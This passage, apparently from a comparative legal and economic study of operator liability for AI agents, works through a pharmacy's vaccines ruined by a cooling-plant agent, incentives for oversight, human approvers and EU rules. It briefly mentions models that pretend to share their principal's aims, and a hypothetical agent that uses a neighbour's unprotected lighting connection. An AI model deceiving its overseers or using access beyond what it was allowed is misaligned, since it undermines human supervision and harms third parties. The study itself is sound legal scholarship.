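German organisational duties go furthest in this direction. According to Mayrhofer, a principal must also coordinate how people and technical devices work together. This adds a source of fault that an operator without software does not have. Employees who work with an AI system may trust it too much and stop checking it, or trust it too little and override it when it is right, and the firm must guard against both. The Federal Court of Justice requires only what is possible and reasonable, so an operator that has done this is not liable, and its victim is in the first of the two situations.

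Rules on disclosure and the burden of proof help with the second, but the victim first has to get to court. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), commenting on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement, gives the example of a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The injured person still has the fridge but probably cannot access the software. The association expects lawyers to consider such a case very risky, so the victim may not find anyone to bring it. It represents claimants' lawyers and has an interest in easier claims, but the difficulty is real, particularly before the operator has to disclose documents.

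Under California's ban on the autonomy defence, victims must still prove fault, but a similar ban would be useful in England. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers fears that a court might treat behaviour a system learned after release as a new cause that breaks the link between the developer's decisions and the harm. Nobody would then be liable, a result it calls a "justice gap". No English judge has decided this question, and a ban would settle it in advance.

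Replacing people with software makes no difference to some victims and may even help a few. English employers owe their staff a safe system of work, which Mishcon de Reya lists among the non-delegable duties that are likely to cover harm done by AI. If the overheated plant room had injured one of the operator's employees, that employee would have a stronger claim than the pharmacy. Someone hit by a car in Britain normally has to prove that the driver was careless, but the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 introduced strict liability for automated vehicles, so a victim would have an easier claim if software had been driving. As of February 2026, no victim could benefit from this because the government had not yet listed any vehicle under the Act.

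### Should victims be equally protected?

Several scholars consider it unfair that a victim's rights should depend on whether the operator used a person or a machine. Lim and Morgan argue in *Tort Law and AI* (2024) that tort law should be "tech-impartial". It should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that creates as much risk as the method it replaces, and victims should not lose rights when a firm switches. They propose a statute extending vicarious liability to AI systems in commercial settings.

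Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, starts from corrective justice, the idea that tort law makes a wrongdoer repair the loss caused by the wrong. Huberman would make a firm that deploys a machine liable for the wrongs the machine causes in the course of that deployment. The machine would be an agent in law without being a legal person. When nobody did wrong, the law treats harm done by a machine much like harm done by a storm, which Huberman finds unconvincing if somebody put the machine to work. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts need no new category, because judges already infer and impute intent, and existing doctrines can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it. That may persuade an American state court, which is free to depart from the Restatement. English and Chinese judges have less freedom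 to adapt the law, so in those countries Lim and Morgan's statute is the more realistic route.

Equal protection could also mean protecting victims of software as well as victims of employees in the same country, or protecting victims equally across countries. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2021) summarises a 2019 proposal by advisers to the European Commission that liability for autonomous systems should be no less severe than liability for human helpers. Each country would extend its existing rule to these systems. An English operator would become strictly liable. Mayrhofer notes that an analogy with German law on helpers would not produce strict liability, so a German operator could still escape liability by proving due care. The differences between countries would therefore remain. Making all operators strictly liable would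 remove those differences, but German victims of software would then be better protected than German victims of employees.

Under either meaning, a court needs a standard for judging the machine. The advisers preferred to judge it by the standard for human helpers until machines outperform people, and against comparable technology after that. Comparing software with people is difficult because they fail in different situations. Mayrhofer describes an AI driver that is safer than a human on familiar roads but causes an accident at an unfamiliar traffic sign abroad, where a human might have stopped and asked a pedestrian what it meant. The software is at fault by the standard of a careful human, although it may cause fewer accidents overall.

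Making operators liable for AI agents on the same terms as for employees would reward safer technology in proportion to the accidents it prevents. Suppose that careless technicians cause four accidents in ten years, and that an AI agent would cause only one, of a kind that no technician would have caused. As an employer, the operator pays for four accidents. If the same rule covered the AI agent, it would pay for one and would still gain by switching. Under fault liability, a careful operator using the agent pays for none, and the victim bears the loss. Equal treatment would discourage the switch only if courts also made operators pay for accidents that even a careful technician would have caused.

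Bertolini and Episcopo argue that "artificial intelligence" covers applications too diverse for one rule, with degrees of autonomy ranging from a vacuum cleaner to an expert system. Existing law treats medical malpractice, traffic accidents and financial intermediaries separately, and they think it should do the same for AI. This is a stronger objection to one strict rule for all AI than to equal treatment, because under equal treatment, software that takes over a nurse's task would come under the rules for nurses. But equal treatment still needs a boundary, since automatic lifts replaced lift attendants and hardly anyone would want to treat a lift as staff. An operator would need to know at what point a program has enough choice of its own to count as a replacement for an employee.

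Another group doubts that the law of human helpers suits software at all. *AI Agents are not ready*, a 2026 paper on American agency law, points out that this law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. It adds that liability cannot deter software. That objection is weak, since vicarious liability mainly deters the employer, and careless employees seldom pay anyway. The number of parties is a more serious problem, though the Chinese rule for dispatched workers shows that a legislature can make one of two employers primarily liable.

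Desai and Riedl (2026) prefer to identify the problems that AI agents might cause and ask how computer science can solve them, rather than apply rules made for people to software. They argue that standard software engineering, such as dividing a system into clients and servers, addresses several of these problems with methods arguably stronger than those the law uses to discipline a human agent. If they are right, there will be fewer accidents, but engineering does not compensate the victims of those that still happen. Herbosch's view that AI is not uniquely disruptive is no objection to equal protection either, because the pharmacy's position would weaken in the same way if the operator replaced its technician with a well-understood machine that failed.

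### Employee, contractor, animal or machine

The choice of comparison matters because each one has different legal consequences. If an AI agent is treated like an employee, the operator is liable without fault in four of the five systems (in Korea, in practice), and in Germany it is liable unless it proves due care. The software resembles an employee in the legally relevant ways, since it works in the operator's business within limits the operator sets, and the operator can switch it off. Recourse would be different, because an operator cannot recover money from software and would have to turn to the developer. Courts would also have to define the software's job. Changing the cooling setting was part of the AI agent's job, however absurd the value it chose. That is harder to say of an AI agent that finds an unprotected connection to the neighbour's lighting and turns the lights off to save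 electricity.

If an AI agent resembles a contractor, its operator is liable only for choosing or instructing it badly. The comparison has some support, because an outside firm supplies the skill and the operator does not determine each step. But the contractor rule assumes that a second business is liable for each careless act. With a bought-in AI agent, the only other business is the developer, which the pharmacy can sue for a defect or for the developer's own carelessness. Protecting the operator as if it had hired a contractor would therefore take away the pharmacy's claim against the operator without giving it a contractor to sue instead.

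Comparing AI agents to animals suggests strict liability, at least in part. In AG München's *Tierhalterhaftung bei durch Hundeverhalten ausgelöster Schreckreaktion* (2026), a parcel courier fled from dogs running out of a house and jumped onto the bonnet of their keeper's car. The Munich local court refused the keeper compensation for the scratches because the keeper's own share of responsibility outweighed the courier's. The court justified section 833 by the unpredictability of animals, a reason that fits AI agents well. Common-law judges instead base strict liability for wild animals on exceptional danger. Huberman therefore rejects the comparison, because many machines will be less dangerous than the people they replace. A German court would also have to decide which harms are typical of software, even though people make many of the same mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong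 account.

Most courts and official statements now treat the AI agent as a machine, so the operator is liable for its own fault and the producer for defects. *Machines Without Principals*, an American article from 2014, already expressed doubt that fully autonomous machines would be mere tools, but described a machine that was not the agent of some person or company as hard to imagine. The new EU directive will extend product liability to software, which improves the position of victims. Germany has to adopt the change by 9 December 2026, according to *KI-Risiken sind in vielen Haftpflichtpolicen noch „silent“ mitversichert* (Fiedler, 2026).

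No single comparison suits every AI agent. The cooling plant's agent is most like an employee, because the operator gave the technician's task to software that it configured and could stop. If the operator had instead ordered the cooling as a service from a firm that ran the AI agent itself, that firm would be a contractor. Sparing the operator liability would then be fair to the pharmacy only if the firm were liable for its AI agent as it would be for its staff.

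## How liability rules change what operators spend on oversight

Liability rules affect how closely an operator watches its AI agent, as well as who pays for accidents. An operator has more reason to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them. Economists compare the rules by working out what a precaution costs and saves the operator under each one.

Suppose a nightly check of the cooling plant costs 2,000 euros a year. Without it, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the AI agent picks a bad setting and ruins the pharmacy's stock, worth 200,000 euros, which is an average loss of 4,000 a year. The check catches most bad settings in time and cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent, an average loss of 1,000 a year. Counting everyone's costs, the total is 3,000 a year with the check and 4,000 without it, so the check is worth having. But the operator considers only the costs it bears, and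 these depend on the law. The figures are invented, and they leave out the operator's reputation and the cost of lawsuits.

| Situation | Operator's yearly cost with the check | Operator's yearly cost without it | Does it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 3,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Fault liability, victims can always prove carelessness | 2,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Fault liability, 40 per cent of victims can prove it | 2,000 | 1,600 | No |
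| Presumed fault, 500 a year for records | 2,500 | 4,000 | Yes, and it keeps records |
| Strict liability, victims trace half of all losses without the check and all losses with it | 3,000 | 2,000 | No |
| Strict liability, operator has assets of only 80,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | No |

### Strict liability, fault and presumed fault

Under strict liability the operator pays for every accident, so its costs equal society's. It makes the check because 3,000 is less than 4,000.

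Under fault liability, an operator that makes the nightly check has taken due care and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. If every victim of a careless operator can prove the carelessness, the operator chooses between spending 2,000 a year on the check and paying an average of 4,000 a year in damages. If only 40 per cent can, because some never find out what the AI agent did and others will not risk the cost of experts, average damages fall to 1,600 and the operator saves 400 a year by skipping the check. With these figures, fault liability stops giving operators a financial reason to check once fewer than half of the victims can prove their case, even if judges require a nightly check in every case they hear.

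Under presumed fault, the operator must prove that it took care, and suitable records cost 500 a year. Its cheapest option is to check and keep records, which costs 2,500. If it checks without keeping records, it cannot prove its care and must also pay for the remaining accidents, for a total of 3,000. If it does neither, it pays 4,000. The operator no longer benefits from the victim's ignorance of the plant. But the records prevent no accidents, so the total cost to society is 3,500, which is 500 more than under strict liability.

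In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) warn that under rules based on due care, firms will supervise too little if courts set the standard too low and too much if they set it too high. Suppose courts required someone to watch the plant all night, which would cost 2,800 a year and cut the chance of a loss to 0.25 per cent. The operator would comply, because doing only the nightly check would now count as careless and cost it 3,000, including expected damages. Yet the total cost, including expected losses, would rise to 3,300. Under strict liability, the operator would choose only the nightly check.

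### Checks that expose the operator

Strict liability can also discourage supervision. Suppose the plant keeps no log of its own. If nobody inspects it, the pharmacy traces only half of its losses to the operator and blames its own fridge for the rest. A nightly check leaves a dated note of every wrong setting, and the pharmacy can use these notes as evidence to trace every loss to the operator. An operator that checks pays 3,000 a year on average, 1,000 more than one that does not.

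Strict liability can discourage a firm from monitoring its employees, because monitoring exposes wrongs for which the firm is then fined. Arlen and Kraakman call such results the "perverse effects" of strict liability. Their article is about crimes and other deliberate wrongs by employees, though they think the analysis also applies, with modifications, to accidents. In their example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. If the firm monitors, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the wrongs, so the average number of fines rises from one to one and a half. A larger fine would make monitoring even less attractive.

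The cooling plant is a less extreme case. The operator pays for an accident once in 200 years on average with the check, and once in 100 without it. Damages of more than twice the loss would make the check worthwhile. But an operator that did check would then pay more than the harm it caused, and might give up software worth using. If victims traced fewer than a quarter of the losses that occurred without the check, no amount of damages would persuade the operator to check.

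Strict liability encourages some kinds of oversight more than others. A strictly liable operator has good reason to set a narrow limit on the temperatures the AI agent may choose, because the limit prevents accidents without creating evidence. Logs and later audits mainly show what went wrong, so the operator will tend to neglect them and spend money on limits and cut-offs instead. This may not matter to the pharmacy, but it means people will learn little about how the software fails.

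Arlen and Kraakman also object that under strict liability, employees may not believe that a firm will monitor them. Once the threat of monitoring has deterred them, carrying it out only costs the firm money and exposes it to liability. A duty to monitor makes the threat credible. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because an operator does not normally have to persuade software that somebody is watching. That could change, since Gabison and Xian list models that pretend to share their principal's aims among the threats to supervision.

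### Operators that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that firms may take too little care when they cannot pay for all the harm they could cause. An operator with 80,000 euros, for example, can lose at most that amount in an accident. Accidents cost it an average of 1,600 euros a year if it does not check and 400 if it does, but checking costs another 2,000. Not checking saves it 800 euros a year, so it does not check, even though the law makes it liable for the whole loss.

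Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under fault liability. Under strict liability, the check would reduce the average payments of an operator with 120,000 by 1,800 a year, which is less than the check costs. Under fault liability, the check would free the operator from all liability and save it 2,400, so it would check. Fault liability loses this advantage if victims often fail to prove fault, and the operator with 80,000 would not check under either rule.

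Such an operator also has little reason to buy insurance. If it insured the whole 200,000, three-fifths of its premium would cover losses it could not have paid itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI models, concludes that insurance must be compulsory for this reason.

Many suppliers of AI may have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to AI products that give legal help, which often come from young companies with limited funds. These companies also limit their liability by contract, so a customer with a good claim may face both a cap on damages and a company that cannot pay. A large company could deliberately create the same problem by running its AI agents through a subsidiary with few assets. One remedy Shavell discusses is to make the owners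 of a company with few assets liable for its wrongs.

### Too many AI agents

Fault liability leaves some harm with victims even if every careless operator has to pay. An operator that makes the nightly check still causes losses averaging 1,000 a year. The pharmacy bears these losses, so the operator ignores them when it decides whether to use an AI agent at all.

Suppose an AI agent adjusts the plant at night, which nobody did before, and saves 2,500 euros of electricity a year. Under fault liability, the operator spends 2,000 euros on checks, keeps 500 and uses the agent. But the remaining accidents cost 1,000 euros, so society is 500 euros worse off. Under strict liability, the operator would also have to pay for those accidents, so it would not use the agent.

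The distortion can be larger when software replaces staff. Suppose a technician and an AI agent would make the same careless mistakes and need the same nightly check. In England, the United States, China and, in practice, Korea, the operator is strictly liable for the technician's mistakes, so it keeps the check and pays 3,000 a year for checks and compensation. If it switches to the AI agent and only 40 per cent of victims can prove the operator's fault, it drops the check and pays 1,600 in compensation. The switch saves it 1,400 a year, before any savings on wages, but raises the total cost of checks and accidents from 3,000 to 4,000.

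Extending employers' liability to AI agents would remove that gain, but operators would still not pay for every accident. Arlen and Kraakman point out that an employer is not liable for accidents that its staff could not have avoided with due care, so employers also do too much of the activities that cause them. They cite a proposal by Polinsky and Shavell to make firms pay for those accidents as well. For AI agents, this would mean strict liability even for harm caused by settings that a careful technician might have chosen.

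The case for strict liability assumes that the operator receives all the benefit of its AI agent. If other firms learn from the operator's experience, a deployment that loses it money may still be worthwhile for society, which is roughly why China's Supreme People's Court wanted to leave room for innovation. That reasoning supports some help for early adopters, but it does not explain why a firm harmed by the agent should pay for it.

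### Reduced liability, insurance and logs

Arlen and Kraakman would combine the two kinds of rule. A firm would pay for the harm whether or not it monitored properly, but it would face a higher penalty if it had not. In the cooling plant example, an operator that checks might owe the actual loss of 200,000, and one that does not might owe 400,000, to make up for the half of its accidents that nobody traces. Not checking would then cost 4,000 a year and checking 3,000, as in the original comparison.

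American criminal law already does something similar. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced the penalties of firms with compliance programmes. Doing the same in a claim for compensation is harder, because ordinary damages equal the victim's loss. The extra 200,000 would have to be a fine or punitive damages, which American courts can award for reckless conduct but German courts do not award. Legislators could instead reduce the damages that a careful operator owes, but the pharmacy would then bear part of its own loss.

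Another way to protect firms that monitor is to stop others from using their findings against them. By the end of 1996, at least eighteen American states had a privilege of this kind for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that the privilege works well, because it also keeps the evidence from anyone who wants to punish the employees responsible. The problem would be worse with AI agents, because the operator's log may be the only evidence the pharmacy has.

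Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money for the victim, but it improves care only if the insurer can observe that care. Suppose checking the plant costs the operator 2,000 euros a year. If the insurer can tell whether the operator checks, it will charge 1,000 a year with the check and 4,000 without it, so the operator will spend 2,000 to save 3,000. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and the operator saves 2,000 by not checking. Insurance can then reduce care, because an operator with 150,000 euros of its own at stake would have made the check under strict liability but stops once it has full cover. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same general result. Legislators could instead require operators to own a minimum amount, but a threshold of 200,000 euros would exclude small firms that were able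 and willing to pay the average loss of 1,000 a year.

Logs help with several of these problems. Soder and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents' decisions to be logged, and that insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If every operator has to keep a log, the pharmacy can trace its loss whether or not anyone made the nightly check, and a strictly liable operator no longer gains by skipping the check. Under fault liability, logs restore the incentive to check if they raise the share of victims who can prove carelessness above one half. They also let an insurer see how carefully an operator works.

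A duty to keep logs needs a penalty for ignoring it. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should divide fault by reconstructing how a person and an AI system planned an action together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better where the evidence for this is missing. A legislature could enforce the duty by making operators strictly liable when they have no usable log. Operators would then have much the same incentives as under presumed fault, and would choose to check the AI system's work and keep records.

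### Evidence from factories, mines and oil wells

The best evidence on whether employers respond to liability concerns injuries to their own workers. Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three American states introduced workers' compensation, under which employers paid part of an injured worker's losses regardless of fault. Before that, workers normally had to prove the employer was careless. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reviews studies of what happened to fatal accidents afterward.

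Chelius used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 and found that the new laws reduced deaths from machinery. When Buffum reanalysed the figures with more control variables, some versions of the analysis showed a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Buffum also found that railway accidents fell after a 1906 federal law removed some of the employers' defences, although railway workers still had to prove fault.

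Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that the fatal accident rate in mines was 28 per cent higher under workers' compensation. According to Fishback and Kantor, miners earned money by the ton, and once they could count on compensation, some worked faster and put off propping up the roof. Mine owners could have prevented this only by hiring many more supervisors, and they found it cheaper to pay for the accidents. A mine foreman had to walk long distances underground and needed a day to visit sixty men, while a factory foreman could see sixty workers in two hours or watch them from a catwalk. Factory owners could also put guards on the machines.

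The pharmacy is not paid by the ton and gains nothing from letting its vaccines overheat, so only part of this applies to it. But the cost of supervision matters for AI agents too. Checking a temperature against a fixed limit is cheap, so liability should have a large effect on the operator of a cooling plant. Judging whether an AI agent has given sound legal advice takes an expert's time, and an operator might prefer to pay for the mistakes, as the mine owners did.

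Texas provides evidence on firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. In 2001 it began to require oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Violations of water protection rules by small drillers then fell noticeably, while those by large drillers hardly changed. Many small firms produced less, and those with the worst records left the industry. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study of this change, found that most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This is what Shavell's theory predicts if insurers can judge how careful a firm is. Insurers may find that harder with AI agents, which have short records and change with every update.

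### Does a human approver prevent harm?

Many operators have a person approve what their AI agent proposes. This person may catch mistakes, or may only give the operator evidence of oversight to show a court and someone to blame.

Suppose the cooling plant's AI agent asked for approval of forty changes a night. With a 2 per cent chance of a loss each year, the approver would see about 730,000 requests for each one that ruined the vaccines. Few people could stay attentive. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research in which people relied too much on a computer's advice and became complacent, even though the final decision was formally theirs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the way firms now build and use AI agents makes human overseers worse at their job, and that training may reinforce the problem. Both papers discuss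 remedies, such as screens designed to make reviewers think before they accept a suggestion.

The law can give an operator a reason to employ an approver who catches nothing. Suppose an employee who only clicks "approve" costs 1,000 euros a year. If judges accept the click as due care, the operator pays 1,000 for the approver instead of 2,000 for the nightly check, and escapes liability for accidents that cost the pharmacy 4,000. If judges ask whether the approver could realistically have noticed a bad setting, the operator pays 1,000 for the approver and up to 4,000 for the accidents, so the real check is the better choice. Under strict liability, the operator has no reason to employ such an approver. Judges may find it hard to decide whether the approver could realistically have noticed, because, as Arlen and Kraakman observe, it is easier to verify that a firm installed a device than that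 a person paid attention.

Having a human approver can also help the victim. Outside Germany, the operator would in effect be strictly liable for an employee who approved an absurd temperature without reading it, so the pharmacy would not have to show that the operator had organised its oversight badly. This liability gives operators a reason to involve no human, which is a form of the problem that Arlen and Kraakman describe. If nobody could have assessed so many requests, the approver was not careless, but the operator was probably careless to rely on that approver.

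Approvers seldom end up paying, but they may still lose their jobs or reputations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person who approves the last step is exposed, while whoever designed the faulty component that caused the error is not. The book applies Shavell's reasoning to the whole chain of firms and concludes that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. In the test case, the nightly check would not lead the developer to test the software more thoroughly.

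An experiment suggests that ordinary people also shift blame in unhelpful ways. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, with harms such as a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. The participants divided fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself, and 36 per cent gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that software cannot bear legal fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. The system's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the system, depending on the counting method.

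The wide range makes the size of the effect uncertain, and real jurors hear evidence and discuss it with each other. But if jurors moved 10 per cent of the fault to the pharmacy, for instance because it had no fridge alarm, the pharmacy would lose 20,000 euros in most American states and everything in the few that bar claims by victims who were at all careless. If they moved the fault to an approver, the operator would still pay as the approver's employer. Moving it to an independent user would be a greater problem for the victim, who might be unable to collect that user's share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the whole amount. This would protect victims if a user were insolvent, but not if jurors blamed the victims themselves.

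To make human oversight more than a formality, the EU's AI Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, and providers to design systems that people can oversee. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that overreliance on software depends both on its design, which the provider controls, and on working conditions, which the firm using it controls. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the rules assume people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse its actions, which is often difficult with AI agents. If an agent overheats a vaccine storeroom overnight, the operator can correct the setting in the morning but cannot restore the vaccines. For such harms, a limit that the agent cannot exceed is safer than a person who approves its requests.

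### What operators in the five countries can expect

In Germany, an operator that uses a technician has a reason to check the plant and keep records, because it can avoid liability by proving due care. If it uses an AI agent, the rule for neighbours probably gives it the same reason in the pharmacy's case. But where the only people at risk are strangers who aren't neighbours, an operator may save money by not checking.

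In England, claimants can obtain an operator's documents through disclosure, so a careless operator probably has to pay damages often enough to justify the check when 200,000 euros are at stake. Oversight is likely to be weakest where an AI agent causes many losses that are each too small to sue over.

The same is true in the United States, where California's ban on the autonomy defence slightly improves victims' chances, but jurors who blame the victim reduce them. Where courts can award punitive damages, an operator that knowingly ignored warnings may face more than the 4,000 a year in the model.

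Under the fault standard in article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, victims in China bear the remaining 1,000 a year. An operator may gain by not keeping logs, since a judge could demand them.

Korean employers have a reason to supervise their staff but little reason to document the supervision, because courts rarely accept the due-care defence. The operator of an AI agent may skip checks on the agent if it expects most victims to fail to prove fault, unless it owns the plant and a court is likely to treat a missing alarm as a defect.

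## The European Union's attempts at common rules on AI liability

The European Union (EU) has tried since 2019 to give people harmed by AI similar claims in all its member states. Each state has its own tort law, including its own rules on liability for helpers. The main exception is liability for defective products, which the states have shared a directive on since 1985. A *directive* is an EU law that each state must turn into national legislation by a deadline, while an EU *regulation* applies directly. The European Commission proposes both, and they normally need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. So far the EU has agreed on new liability rules for the producers of AI, but not for its operators.

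### The experts' proposal of 2019

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019) advised the Commission to treat operators of autonomous technology like principals of human helpers. The report based this on the "principle of functional equivalence", reasoning that a firm benefits from delegating work whether a person or a machine does it.

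In the experts' example, a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, even though the hospital has taken every possible precaution. If a surgeon it employed had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have had to pay under national rules of vicarious liability, so in the experts' view it should also pay for harm done by the robot. They noted a precedent in Roman law, which held owners liable for wrongs committed by enslaved people, whom it treated as property.

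The experts could not settle how to judge a surgical robot's performance. If the robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, it has clearly performed badly. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots on the market would have made, the experts would ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as they would with an X-ray machine. The hospital's liability then depends on its own care in buying equipment, so the proposal protects victims less as machines become better than people.

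The other difficulty was that member states have different rules on liability for harm done by human helpers, so extending each state's rule to machines would have led to different results in the test case.

| Country | Employer's liability to a stranger for an employee's carelessness | Same rule applied to the cooling plant's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| France | Strict | The operator pays |
| Poland | Strict, if the employee was at fault | The operator pays |
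| Germany | Presumed fault | The operator pays unless it proves due care |
| Austria | Only if the employee was unfit for the task, or the employer knew that the employee was dangerous | The operator probably does not pay, because it chose a reputable product |

But the experts also wrote that states should ideally remove differences between their rules for comparable risks. An Austrian pharmacy would have had equally little protection against harm done by people and by software.

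Other recommendations did not depend on national rules about helpers. The experts favoured strict liability for technology that moves in public spaces and can typically cause serious harm, such as drones and delivery robots. Where one firm decides how to use a system and another runs it continuously in the background, the firm with more control over the risk would be liable. They thought strict liability less suitable for stationary machines in a confined space, which probably describes the cooling plant.

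Producers would also have to build logging into their products where proportionate. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have proved. An operator that lost a case only because the product kept no log could recover the damages from the producer.

### The Parliament's resolution of 2020

The European Parliament cannot propose legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution on a *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) with a draft regulation attached. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions. The regulation would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals.

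Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* lists harm to life, health and property among the damage covered. The draft limited compensation to two million euros for death or injury and one million for property damage, and it made insurance compulsory. For every other system, the operator would have been liable unless it proved that it was not at fault, which it could do by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. It could not defend itself by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

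The rule for ordinary systems resembles section 831 of the German Civil Code, with software in the helper's place. In the test case, the cooling plant would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the operator would have had to prove that checking the logs weekly was adequate. That burden of proof would have helped the pharmacy more than anything the EU has proposed or enacted since.

The effect of such a uniform rule in each country would have depended on that country's law on liability for harm done by employees. In Germany, someone harmed by software would have been about as well protected as someone harmed by an employee. In France and Poland, the person harmed by software would have been worse off, and in Austria better off.

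### The AI Liability Directive, 2022 to 2025

The Commission's more cautious proposal, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), kept each state's definition of fault and changed only how victims could prove their claims. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022), it applied only to fault-based claims outside contract. McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, described rebuttable presumptions as a comparatively mild tool, which the Commission preferred to reversing the whole burden of proof.

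The first of its two mechanisms was disclosure, which applied only to high-risk systems. Suppose a firm screens job applicants with such a system, and a rejected applicant suspects that the firm ignored the rules for high-risk systems. The applicant would first have to ask the firm for the evidence. If the firm refused and the claim was plausible, a court could order it to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the firm disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty unless the firm proved otherwise.

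The second mechanism was a presumption of causation. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) mentions a firm that delivers parcels by drone and does not follow the instructions for use. If the instructions forbid flying in strong wind, and the firm does so and a drone drops a parcel on a passer-by, the passer-by can prove the breach and the injury. Normally, the passer-by would also have to prove that the software would have held on to the parcel in calmer air. Under the proposal, it would have been enough that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the software did. The firm could have rebutted the presumption, for example by proving that a bird had hit the drone. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the victim.

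Neither mechanism would have helped the pharmacy much. The log already shows that the wrong setting caused the damage, but the pharmacy would struggle to prove that the operator was careless. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed carelessness only after a firm had disobeyed a disclosure order, and it could not have ordered disclosure about an ordinary cooling plant.

The Commission also dropped the experts' comparison between AI and human helpers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023) describes the aim as giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Someone injured by a conventional machine must usually prove that its operator was at fault, so the Commission could leave operators under fault liability and still say that victims were treated equally. With this new comparison, the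 Commission also avoided having to choose which country's rule on liability for employees to follow.

Legislators put the proposal aside while they finished the EU's AI Act and the new rules on defective products. In 2024 the Commission's staff adapted the text to the AI Act, and the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) contains that version. By then the proposal had few firm supporters. Industry associations argued that it would duplicate the AI Act and the product rules and add to firms' costs, and several governments doubted that it was needed. Consumer organisations thought it too weak because victims would still have to prove fault. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting an opinion for the Parliament's internal market committee, called adopting the proposal premature and unnecessary.

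In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German member responsible for the proposal in the Parliament's legal affairs committee, objected, but the Commission formally withdrew it later that year.

The proposal failed because governments and firms were unwilling to accept even a measure that made claims easier to prove so soon after two other laws. Different national rules on helpers do not explain the failure, since the proposal left them untouched. The new product rules cover defective software but not an operator that uses sound software carelessly, so the objection that they made the proposal unnecessary is only partly right.

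### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union did pass a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024, published in German as *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces the 1985 directive, which already made producers strictly liable for defects. The new directive's original text applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", although it was meant to start on that day. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date to "after 8 December", so products first marketed on 9 December are covered.

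EU law now treats software as a product, whether a customer receives it in a device, downloads it or uses it over the internet. Whether software is a product remains an open question in England, China and Korea. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is information or a defect in the software.

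A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must take into account any ability of the product to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that later arise from its updates, or from its failure to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software. This follows the experts' advice of 2019. They also wanted producers of unpredictable technology to lose the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but the directive keeps that defence and lets member states restrict it.

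The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the rules on evidence are more generous than before. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must presume a defect in three situations, which PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) also describes as triggers in the German bill:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence;
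- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

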